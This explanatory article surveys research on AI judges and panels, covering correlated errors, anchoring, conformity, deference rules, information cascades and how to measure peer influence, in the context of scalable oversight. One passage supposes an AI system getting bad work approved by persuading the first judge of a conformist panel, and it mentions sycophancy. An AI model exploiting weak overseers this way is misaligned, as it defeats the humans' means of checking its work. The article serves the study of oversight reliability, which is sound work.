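# Whether weaker AI evaluators are more easily swayed by other evaluators' verdicts

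## What does it mean for one evaluator to be swayed by another?

An evaluator is swayed by another when it reaches a different verdict because it saw the other's. This can happen to examiners who mark the same essay and to doctors who give second opinions. It can also happen to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which now grade a great deal of the text and code that other models produce. Several models often grade the same answer, and some designs let each one see what the others decided. If less capable graders are swayed more easily than capable ones, that is a problem for any plan that uses weak graders to check strong systems, and such plans are common in AI safety.

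A judge is a person or model that grades, ranks or rules on an answer. An AI judge is a language model in that role (researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge").

### AI judges and panels

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI judge as a model that receives an item to evaluate, along with a context containing the instructions and any earlier history, and generates an evaluation. The evaluation may be a score from 1 to 10, a yes or no, a choice between two answers, or a pick from a longer list. The main attraction of AI judges is their cost. Expert graders are thorough but expensive, while older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE mostly count the words a text shares with a reference, which reveals little about the quality of a story. AI judges fall somewhere between the two. Earlier studies reviewed in *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026)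 found substantial agreement between AI judges and human preferences in tasks including dialogue, summarisation and code. Companies already use AI judges in production to score outputs for training, moderate content and decide whether a draft needs another revision, according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026).

Any single AI judge has biases, such as favouring longer answers, so developers often poll several judges and take the majority verdict. The reasoning goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter does better than chance and the voters err independently, the accuracy of a majority vote rises towards 100% as the panel grows.

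AI judges fail the independence condition badly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The models kept making mistakes on the same items. Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes, meaning how many independent judges would carry the same information as the panel:

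$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18 effective judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.51 for a different panel of ten.

Kohli's nine judges never saw each other's answers, so none of that overlap came from influence. It probably came from similar training. A judge that copied the others would add to the overlap, because its vote would add no new evidence.

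### Judges weaker than what they judge

Scalable oversight is the use of weaker evaluators to supervise more capable systems. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) proposed studying it through "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task where a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model, and experts check the results only at the end.

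Debate is one of the best-known proposals. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI agents each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short arguments, after which a human decides who gave the most true and useful information. In one example, about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to its end, without researching holidays. The proposal rests on the hope that it is easier to refute a lie than to tell one.

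Later experiments often use a weaker language model as the judge. They usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single expert argues for one answer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production.

### How a peer verdict reaches a judge

A peer verdict is another evaluator's decision or score on the same item, shown to a judge before it decides. A judge who sees one is exposed, and a judge who sees none is blind. Exposure happens in several ways, some of them unintended:

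- Judges talk. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had panels of three to seven judges deliberate over a case after giving their own answers.
- A lead judge reads a panel's verdicts and rules. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, give the example of several AI reviewers approving a change while a human reviewer objects, with an AI agent deciding which comments to act on.
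- An old score stays in the record. A draft fails, goes back for revision, and returns to the judge with its previous mark still attached. As Kapetanovic and colleagues point out, designers tend to assume that the new judgment is independent anyway.
- Some tasks on crowd-work platforms, which pay many people small sums to label data, are set up to show each worker the labels that earlier workers chose.

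Experimenters also use a simpler method, the bandwagon cue, which is a sentence in the prompt stating that a majority prefers one answer. These forms of influence all reach a language model in much the same way, as extra text in its context.

Debaters are advocates, so their speeches are arguments rather than peer verdicts. But in the version of debate that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic gives a peer verdict with reasons. The critic first declares whether it agrees with a proposed answer, and the judge then rules on that same answer.

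### Anchoring, conformity and sycophancy

Anchoring is a pull towards a number or verdict that the judge saw first, even an irrelevant one. In the standard demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25% on average, while those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran an equivalent test on AI judges. They attached a random "prior score", always below the pass mark, to texts of decent quality, and seven of eight models marked the texts lower than they had without it. The models had no way of knowing that the score was random.

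An evaluator conforms when it adopts a group's answer. The usual measure, the conformity rate, is how often an evaluator adopts its peers' wrong answer on items it first answered correctly. Soffer and colleagues measured it by asking a model questions without any peer answers, keeping only those it got right, and asking each again in a fresh conversation that listed seven scripted peers who all chose the same wrong option.

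Sycophancy is agreement with the user the model is answering. It plausibly comes from training on human ratings, since people tend to rate agreement highly. A peer is a third party, and the model gains nothing from its approval. Soffer and colleagues offer some evidence that conformity to peers has a different source from sycophancy. Their models followed a wrong majority 13.3% of the time when it had no group label, but only 4.2% when the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue" and the majority to "Group Green". A general tendency to please would not obviously produce that drop.

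In real cases, these effects occur together. When an evaluator sees that three others each gave a score of 2 out of 5, those scores are both an anchor and a majority, and researchers can't tell from most experiments on AI judges which of the two influenced the verdict.

### Evidence or pressure

The psychologist Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes the classic experiment on conformity. A participant sat among actors and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. People who did this alone almost never erred. When the actors all named the same wrong line, participants went along with them on about 32% of trials. That figure fell to about 5.5% when a single actor gave the right answer.

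Two kinds of social influence could produce that 32%. Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* argued in 1955 that most investigators had not distinguished them. Under informational influence, people treat others' answers as evidence: if seven people say line B, it may be line B. Under normative influence, people go along to avoid conflict or rejection, whatever they privately believe. Asch's later work shows signs of both. Participants conformed more when the lines were closer in length, as one would expect if they were using others' answers as evidence. They also conformed less when they could write their answers privately, which suggests that some had been trying to avoid embarrassment.

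Language models behave similarly, at least outwardly. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told six models that they were voting in a meeting on whether to display apples or bananas, gave each model a private preference, and said that its colleagues preferred the other fruit. Although the question had no right answer, four of the six conformed more when the prompt made the ballot public than when it kept it anonymous, and five did so when it added that the vote would affect their evaluation. Five also conformed more when told that their colleagues had already seen the room, which is an informational reason to conform. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every model it covered, and more of it in the informational setting than in the normative one.

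A judge who knows less has more reason to treat others' verdicts as evidence, so informational influence predicts that weaker judges will move more, and some of that movement will be sensible. Normative influence makes no such prediction. In the fruit vote, the smaller of two Llama models, with 8 billion parameters, did not respond to any of the conditions, while the 70-billion-parameter model voted with its colleagues every time once the ballot was public. This is weak evidence because it comes from one pair of models on a question of taste, but it does show that a smaller model isn't always easier to sway.

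One evaluator can also sway another by stopping it from checking. Elasky and colleagues distinguish judges that treat a critic's view as a claim to verify from judges that treat it as testimony to summarise. In two of their five model pairings, the rate at which judges verified the answer fell by tens of percentage points after a critic gave its view.

### What "weaker" means

Researchers use "weaker" in three senses, often without saying which.

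One measure of an evaluator's strength is its size, which is the number of values it adjusts in training, called parameters. Size is easy to look up for openly released models, but companies often keep it secret for other models.

Another is average accuracy, meaning how often the judge is right, when blind, across some set of items. Model size is a rough guide to accuracy and sometimes a poor one. In Kohli's panel, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini had nearly identical error rates (35.4% and 35.6%), and the most accurate of the nine judges was Qwen3-32B, an open model of moderate size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on a second set of sentence pairs, so the ranking depends on the test. Among debate researchers, Carro and colleagues rely on public benchmark leaderboards, while Elasky and colleagues use the share of problems each model can solve unaided, which was 12.5% for one judge and 62.5%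 for its debater. That gap may overstate how weak the judge is at judging, because solving a problem and checking someone else's solution are different skills.

The remaining sense of "weaker" is less accurate on the particular item. In this sense, a small model is a strong judge of easy sums, and even the largest model is a weak judge of a question it barely knows enough to answer.

Soffer and colleagues tested twelve models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and found a rank correlation of 0.95 between size and average accuracy. When the models answered without reasoning first, neither measure reliably predicted which models conformed more. Larger and more accurate models tended to conform less, with correlations of around −0.45, but with twelve models that could be chance. Task difficulty was a better predictor. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that the other eleven found hardest,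 and a single model could conform almost never on a task it solved and more than 60% of the time on one it didn't. Task difficulty is itself only a stand-in for accuracy on an item, though a closer one than size. An experiment that compares a small model with a large one on the same hard questions may therefore attribute to size an effect that comes from the small model not knowing the answers.

### The question, and what depends on it

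Susceptibility is how much a judge's verdicts change because of peer verdicts, beyond the inconsistency it would show if asked twice anyway. To compare two judges of different capability, a researcher shows both the same items and the same peer verdicts, then checks how each judge's verdicts differ from those it gives without seeing its peers'. The question is whether susceptibility rises as capability falls, and in which of the three senses of capability.

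The direction of a judge's changes matters as much as their number. After seeing its peers' verdicts, a judge may change a right answer to a wrong one (a harmful revision) or a wrong answer to a right one (a beneficial revision). A judge who is right 60% of the time can gain a lot from peers who are right 80% of the time, so high susceptibility is not a fault in itself. In a study by Bowman and colleagues, people who could consult an unreliable AI assistant on hard questions were swayed mostly for the better. They beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36.

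The question matters because scalable oversight deliberately has a weaker party judge a stronger one, and the gap between them may widen. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled chains in which each supervised model then supervises a stronger one. At a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in three other games, and the rates fell further as the supervised systems grew stronger. Adding judges and letting them confer may do little to help if weak judges readily follow whatever verdict they see. A panel of nine might then simply repeat the first judge's verdict, so a system trying to get bad work approved would need to persuade only that judge. If the verdicts were also used for training, each wrong approval would reinforce flawed work, and the harm would extend beyond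 the case being judged. If weak judges are no more susceptible than strong ones, or change their verdicts mainly when their peers are right, designers could let cheap panels confer and benefit from their members' combined knowledge.

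## How far should a weaker evaluator defer?

A less accurate judge has more peers worth following, so a weak judge that reasons well should be somewhat easier to sway than a strong one. For yes-or-no verdicts, a simple rule determines how much a judge should defer.

### The log-odds rule

Suppose a judge must decide whether an answer is correct, and that "yes" and "no" were equally likely before anyone looked. An evaluator with accuracy $p$ says "yes" with probability $p$ if the answer is correct, and with probability $1-p$ if it isn't. Hearing that evaluator say "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by $p/(1-p)$. If a second evaluator errs independently of the first, its verdict multiplies the odds again, by its own ratio. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each verdict has a weight of

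$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the judge should pick the side with the larger total, counting its own view as one of the verdicts. An evaluator who guesses at random has a weight of zero. One who is wrong more than half the time has a negative weight, because its "yes" is evidence for "no".

The rule is right at least as often as any other way of combining the verdicts, provided the evaluators err independently and their accuracies are known. Berend and Kontorovich's *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits it to Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), a study of groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability.

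*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives an example with five voters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than one of the better voters alone. Weighting each vote by the log-odds that the voter is right raises the figure to 92.7%. With these weights, the two better voters decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. The weaker voters help the group beat its best member here, but only because their votes count for less. When abilities are closer together, equal votes can be best. For three voters who are right 60%, 65% and 70% of the time, the optimal rule is a simple majority, which is right about 72% of the time.

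The same arithmetic shows when a single judge should defer to its peers. In each case below, the judge has reached one verdict and all its peers have reached the other.

| Judge's accuracy (weight) | Peers who disagree | Peers' total weight | Sensible response | Chance of then being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (0.41) | one at 0.8 | 1.39 | follow the peer | 73% |
| 0.9 (2.20) | one at 0.8 | 1.39 | keep its own verdict | 69% |
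| 0.9 (2.20) | two at 0.8, independent | 2.77 | follow the peers | 64% |
| 0.9 (2.20) | two at 0.8 that always err together | 1.39 | keep its own verdict | 69% |

In the last case the second peer adds nothing, since anyone who knows the first peer's verdict already knows the second's. Shapley and Grofman recommend treating voters like these as a single bloc with one weight, based on how often the bloc is right.

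Over many items, the weaker judge in the table will look far more susceptible than the stronger one, even though both respond to the peer in the way that maximizes their accuracy. A judge with 60% accuracy disagrees on 44% of items with an independent peer that has 80% accuracy. If it follows the peer every time, it makes beneficial revisions on 32% of all items and harmful ones on 12%, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The judge with 90% accuracy never changes a verdict in response to the same peer.

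In experiments with scripted peers, a weaker judge can conform every time and still be deferring sensibly. Suppose the experimenter makes the peer wrong every time, but the judge has good reason to think the peer is right 80% of the time. If the judge is less accurate than that on its own, it is sensible for it to adopt the peer's verdict whenever they disagree, and its conformity rate will be 100%. A high conformity rate is evidence of a fault only if the judge gave its peers more weight than their apparent reliability justified.

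Many of those experiments also offer more than two options, which makes a verdict count for more. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applies the rule to language models' answers and extends it to questions with $K$ options. If an evaluator's errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, its weight becomes $\ln\big((K-1)p/(1-p)\big)$. With four options, an evaluator that is right only 40% of the time still has a weight of 0.69, because it is twice as likely to choose the correct option as any particular wrong one.

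### When nobody knows the accuracies

The rule treats each evaluator's accuracy as known, but a real judge has to estimate its own accuracy and its peers'. It can test each evaluator on items with known answers and put the results into the formula, but short tests can produce badly wrong weights. For example, a peer that gets five out of five right has an estimated accuracy of 1, which gives it infinite weight.

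Berend and Kontorovich prove that no single rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies when those accuracies are known only from test results. For short tests, they analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This avoids infinite weights but undervalues real experts. It lets five agreeing judges with accuracy 0.6 outvote an expert with accuracy 0.99, while the log-odds rule would require twelve. As the tests get longer, log-odds weights based on the results approach the ideal weights.

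Average accuracy is also the wrong basis for deciding when to defer if a judge is good at some items and bad at others. A judge that is right 90% of the time overall may be guessing on a particular question, and it should then follow anyone who does better than chance on that question. To defer well, a judge has to know which items it is likely to get wrong. A weak judge that doesn't know this could mistakenly follow peers on easy items or hold out on hard ones.

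### Why agreement is worth less than it looks

Independence is the assumption that AI judges most clearly violate. Take the judge at 0.9 again, facing two peers at 0.8 who both disagree with it. If the peers' errors have a correlation of $\phi$, the weight of their joint verdict is

$$\ln\frac{0.64 + 0.16\,\phi}{0.04 + 0.16\,\phi}$$

where the top line is the probability that both are right and the bottom line the probability that both are wrong. The weight falls from 2.77 at $\phi = 0$ to 1.39 at $\phi = 1$, and it drops below the judge's own 2.20 once $\phi$ exceeds about 0.22. A fairly modest overlap is enough to reverse the sensible response.

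The average correlation was 0.39 among Kohli's nine judges, well above that threshold, and 0.21 among the ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, just below it.

The effective number of votes extends this reasoning to a whole panel. If each of $k$ judges has an error variance of $v$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\bar{\phi}$, the variance of the panel's average error is

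$$\frac{v}{k}\,\big[1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}\big]$$

With $n$ independent judges it would be $v/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the formula behind Kohli's figure of 2.18. As the panel grows, the result approaches a ceiling of $1/\bar{\phi}$, which is about 2.6 for judges like Kohli's. A thousand such judges would therefore carry less information, in this sense, than three independent ones. The first five judges account for 1.96 of the 2.18.

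Kohli used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 human annotators, and treated the majority label as correct. To find out how independent judges would have done, Kohli estimated how often each model confused one label with another at each of three levels of difficulty, then simulated the panel 10,000 times per item, drawing every vote separately. The simulation accounts for some items being hard for everyone, but this shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

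Even when all nine judges gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. A judge who sees nine matching verdicts from such a panel should trust them about as much as one verdict from a peer who is right 91% of the time.

Adding a judge can make a panel less accurate. Kohli removed each of the nine judges in turn, and in six cases the majority vote became more accurate. The largest gain, 1.3 percentage points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its error rate was close to the panel's average, but it made many of the same mistakes as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. The other gains were all under one point, and some may be noise. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the majority vote's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

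Some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings of ambiguous sentence pairs, since annotators disagreed a lot on most of the 51 items that every model got wrong. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, a test with definite right answers about which of two responses is better.

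### Stronger judges share more of their mistakes

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, on choosing between pairs of responses from RewardBench. The ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. It also tested three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. They were much more accurate, averaging 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. When one of them was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, nearly eight times as often as if their errors were independent. The errors of models from different companies overlapped about as much as those of pairs of Gemini models, so choosing models from different companies didn't help.

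A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be accurate. The majority of the three frontier models was right on 93% of a 400-pair subset. The majority of the ten open judges was right on only 60% of the same pairs (with ties counted as errors), even though their effective number was 3.75. The effective number describes how much each extra opinion adds, so a judge deciding whom to follow should look at accuracy first.

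These results support a weak judge following one strong peer and giving a second much less weight. Errors by frontier and open models had a correlation of only 0.07, so a frontier model's verdict is nearly independent evidence for a small open model. At 92% accuracy, that verdict has a weight of about 2.4. A second frontier verdict that agrees would double the total if the two were independent, but at a correlation of 0.56 it raises the total to only about 2.9.

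A weaker judge has more reason to defer to a stronger peer in a disagreement if the two tend to make the same errors. They agree when they share a mistake, so their disagreements come mostly from mistakes that only the weaker judge made. If the judge's accuracy is 0.6, the peer's is 0.8, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the peer is right in 81% of their disagreements, up from 73% if their errors were independent.

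Asking one model several times is the least useful way to get more opinions. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, built panels by sampling the same judge repeatedly. On a test of deliberately misleading answer pairs, the samples' errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At 0.94, five samples are equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent.

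People can share errors too, though how much they do varies by task. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the sentence tasks. In Dooskin's *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a report from a company that sells web-page testing, 15 human experts predicted which version of a page had won a real trial. They agreed with each other fairly often but did no better than chance, and together they were worth about 1.8 independent experts. Dooskin attributes this to their reliance on the same folk wisdom about web design.

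### How sensible deference can destroy information

All of those overlaps arose among judges who could not see each other's verdicts. Seeing those verdicts can add to the overlap even when every judge reasons perfectly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described how this happens in 1992. In what they called an "information cascade", a run of people set aside their own evidence and copy the decisions of those who went before.

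Suppose a panel of judges votes in sequence, with each judge seeing all the earlier verdicts, and each would be right 70% of the time when judging blind. The first two judges say "yes". The third examines the answer and thinks it is wrong, but two independent verdicts outweigh one of equal accuracy, so the third judge sensibly says "yes" too. The fourth can work out that the third would have said "yes" regardless of its own opinion, so the third verdict adds no evidence. That leaves the fourth judge in the same position as the third, and it also says "yes". Every later judge does the same, so what they privately noticed is never recorded.

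If the first two judges disagree, their verdicts cancel and the process starts again with the next pair. This assumes a judge facing a tie sticks with its own view. A cascade begins once a pair agrees. Both judges in a pair are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09, so about 16% of cascades settle on the wrong answer, however long the panel is. The majority of nine blind judges with independent errors would be wrong only 10% of the time, and the majority of 99 would almost never be wrong.

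Yet each judge in the cascade has improved its own accuracy by following earlier verdicts, from 70% to about 84%. The group is worse off, though, because a judge that follows gives later judges no new information. This is one reason the order of voting matters when designing a panel.

Weak judges who defer sensibly can also mislead a strong one. Suppose eight judges with accuracy 0.6 have all voted "yes", and a judge with accuracy 0.9 favors "no". If the eight voted blind and independently, their total log-odds weight is 3.24, which exceeds the strong judge's 2.20, so the strong judge should defer. If they voted in sequence and the first two agreed, the other six were copying, so the real weight is only 0.81 and the strong judge should overrule all eight. The verdicts are identical in both cases, so the strong judge also needs a record of what each judge had seen before voting.

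Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with an urn game. Each participant privately saw a draw from one of two urns, then publicly predicted which urn it came from, and was paid for a correct prediction. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early predictions leaned far enough one way to make following them rational.

### Do people follow others when they should?

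Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments of this kind and used the recorded outcomes to estimate which choice would have paid best in each situation. When participants would have done better to follow others against their own evidence, they failed to do so more than half the time. On average, they gave up their own view only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

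That estimate was probably too harsh. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a reply also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pointed out that Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of participants' private evidence from the outcomes, although the experimenters had set it and told the participants what it was. Using the true values and a dataset that shared about 95% of its decisions with the original, they found that participants followed others in 60% of the situations where they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%. Participants gave up their own view once the chance that it was wrong reached about 61%, or odds of roughly 1.6 to 1.

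The bias towards one's own evidence remained after the correction, but it reduced earnings only slightly. Participants earned 87% of what the best choice would have paid when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have relied on their own evidence. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with almost 20,000 observations, in which the bias nearly disappeared.

In log-odds terms, a threshold of 61% means that participants acted as though their own evidence deserved about 0.45 more weight than it did, which is roughly the weight of one extra judge who is right 60% of the time. These games provide little evidence on whether weaker evaluators do this more or less than strong ones. They also make deference unusually easy to get right, because participants know how reliable the private evidence is. A judge reading a peer's verdict on an essay or a piece of code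 seldom knows this.

This kind of bias also benefits the group, because a participant who sticks with private evidence reveals it to everyone who comes later. In the example of judges who are each right 70% of the time, the third judge would have to accept 70% accuracy instead of 84% to give the fourth something new to learn from. The panel could avoid this tradeoff by recording each judge's blind verdict first.

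## How can influence be told apart from noise?

A researcher can record a judge's verdict before it sees its peers' verdicts, then check whether the judge changes its verdict after seeing them. A change doesn't prove influence, because many judges would give a different answer if asked the same question again. Weak judges may change their answers this way more often, and they also guess more, which can make them look easier to sway than they are. The result also depends on which changes the researcher counts.

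### What researchers count

Let $t$ be the correct answer to an item, $a_0$ the evaluator's blind answer, $a_1$ its exposed answer, and $w$ a wrong answer on which its peers agree. Most experiments report at least one of these rates:

$$\text{conformity rate} = P(a_1 = w \mid a_0 = t)$$

$$\text{harmful revision rate} = P(a_1 \neq t \mid a_0 = t)$$

$$\text{beneficial revision rate} = P(a_1 = t \mid a_0 \neq t)$$

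The conformity rate and the harmful revision rate differ only when an evaluator changes a right answer to a wrong one that its peers didn't choose. Soffer and colleagues count these cases in the denominator of the conformity rate but not the numerator. This rarely matters much, since such answers made up only 4.4% of their data.

Other researchers use different names. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, call the beneficial revision rate "utility" ($U$). They also report "resistance" ($R$), the share of right answers that a model keeps, which is one minus the harmful revision rate. If $p$ is the model's baseline accuracy, its accuracy after exposure is

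$$A' = pR + (1-p)U$$

and the change in accuracy is

$$A' - p = (1-p)U - p(1-R)$$

A judge's accuracy improves only if $U/(1-R)$ exceeds $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is its initial accuracy, $U$ is the share of its errors it corrects, and $R$ is the share of its right answers it keeps. A judge that is initially right half the time becomes more accurate if it corrects a larger share of its errors than it loses of its right answers. For a judge that is initially right 90% of the time, the share corrected must be more than nine times the share lost.

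A model can therefore resist its peers more often and still lose more accuracy to them. Song and colleagues found that resistance among Qwen models rose from about 67% at 3 billion parameters to 74% at 14 billion, yet the 14-billion model lost 12% of its blind accuracy to peer influence, while models with 3 billion parameters lost 6% on average. The larger model had more right answers to lose. The test's design also caused some of the loss. Song and colleagues chose each scripted peer's behaviour at random from three types, only one of which produced the right answer, so a peer was right about a third of the time, less often than most of the models were on their own.

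A model can also have high utility and low resistance, or the reverse. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers, and two of the models behaved in nearly opposite ways. The lower half of the table shows the accuracy their revision rates would produce if each model were right 60% of the time before seeing its peers' answers and the six peers always agreed. The calculation also assumes that the peers' errors are independent of the model's, that a model keeps a right answer its peers share, and that it never corrects a wrong answer when its peers are also wrong.

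| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful revision, all peers wrong | 95.5% | 18.4% |
| Beneficial revision, all peers right | 98.2% | 5.0% |
| Accuracy after exposure, if peers are right 80% of the time | 80% | 59% |
| Accuracy after exposure, if peers are right 40% of the time | 41% | 54% |

Qwen2.5-7B almost always copies its peers, so it is about as accurate as they are. Gemma-2-9B mostly ignores them. Gemma would look far better in a study where the peers were always wrong, and Qwen would look far better in one where they were always right, although neither model shows much sign of telling good advice from bad.

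### Inconsistency

Influence can be estimated by subtracting the share of verdicts a judge changes when merely asked again from the share it changes after seeing dissenting peers. For example, if a weak judge changes 35% of its verdicts after seeing dissent and 20% when merely asked again, the difference is 15 percentage points. If a strong judge changes 18% and 5%, the difference is 13 points. Nearly all of the original 17-point gap between the two judges was therefore due to inconsistency.

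Subtracting the flips that re-asking produces is a simplification. A verdict that would have flipped anyway can't be used to measure the peers' influence, and the weak judge has more of these. If dissent also flips every verdict that re-asking flips, then it changed about 19% of the weak judge's remaining verdicts (15 out of 80) and 14% of the strong judge's (13 out of 95). The gap between the judges is then five points, compared with two by subtraction. Either figure is defensible, so small differences between judges deserve little weight.

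AI judges differ a lot in consistency, but weaker ones aren't always less consistent. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs with the temperature at zero, which is supposed to remove randomness by making a model always choose its most likely next word. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. The changes were concentrated on close calls. At a temperature of 1, where models choose words partly at random, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time.

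A judge can be consistent without being accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B repeated its own scores more often than Qwen2.5-7B did (97.3% against 92.3%) but agreed less with human ratings. Repeating an identical prompt also doesn't show how sensitive a judge is to irrelevant changes in the prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 8B was extremely consistent when re-run but changed 37% of its verdicts on one benchmark when the two answers it was comparing swapped places, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Showing a judge its peers' verdicts also changes the prompt, so researchers need to know how a similar change without those verdicts would have affected its judgments.

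Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, measured this directly. They gave six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters a multiple-choice question, recorded the answer, added some text to the conversation and asked again. They varied only the added text, and counted how often a right answer became wrong:

| Added text | Harmful revision |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
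| Six neutral reminders, such as to read the question carefully | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines asserting a wrong answer, attributed to numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same six lines with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Neutral reminders alone overturned almost a fifth of the correct answers, about twice as many as a short request to double-check. A control that repeats the question without peer verdicts should therefore add text of the same length and layout as those verdicts. Otherwise, some of the changes caused by extra text will be mistaken for influence.

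Hu and Qu conclude that most apparent conformity is a response to a repeated answer, regardless of who gives it. This matters less for a panel of judges than for theories of social pressure, because a judge that changes its verdict when its input repeats a peer's answer has still been swayed by that peer.

This background disruption varies greatly between models of similar size. When Qu and colleagues had all six peers say they were unsure, Qwen2.5-7B changed 7% of its answers and Mistral-7B changed 44%. Mistral's harmful revision rate of 61% when all the peers gave the same wrong answer is therefore hard to read as conformity, especially since the rate was already 52% when the peers disagreed and the right answer had the most support.

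Researchers can check which answers a model switches to, which requires no extra condition. Random changes should scatter across the available options, while influence should move answers to the one the peers named. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, rely on this check because, as they acknowledge, they had no neutral-text control. They tested 23 open models. When the models abandoned an answer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they switched to the peers' choice 84% of the time. On questions without answer options, 88% of the replacement answers reproduced the peers' answer exactly. The check doesn't work for a judge that must say yes or no, because any change of mind then matches the dissenting peers' verdict, so such judges need a re-ask condition.

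### Lucky passes

Many studies score only the items that a model first answered correctly, so that any later error looks like the abandonment of something it knew. But some of those first answers were guesses. If a model knows a share $k$ of four-option items and guesses at random on the rest, the lucky share of its right answers is

$$\frac{(1-k)/4}{k + (1-k)/4}$$

If a model can answer 40% of the items and guesses among four options on the rest, lucky guesses make up 0.15/0.55, or about 27%, of its correct answers. For a model that can answer 90%, the share is about 3%. With only two verdicts to choose between, as a judge might have, these shares would rise to 43% and 5%.

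Suppose both models give up 10% of the answers they know and 80% of their lucky guesses when their peers disagree. On four-option items, the weak model would have a conformity rate of 29% and the strong one 12%. The weak model would follow its peers more often because a larger share of its correct answers are lucky guesses, not because it is more likely to give up an answer it knows.

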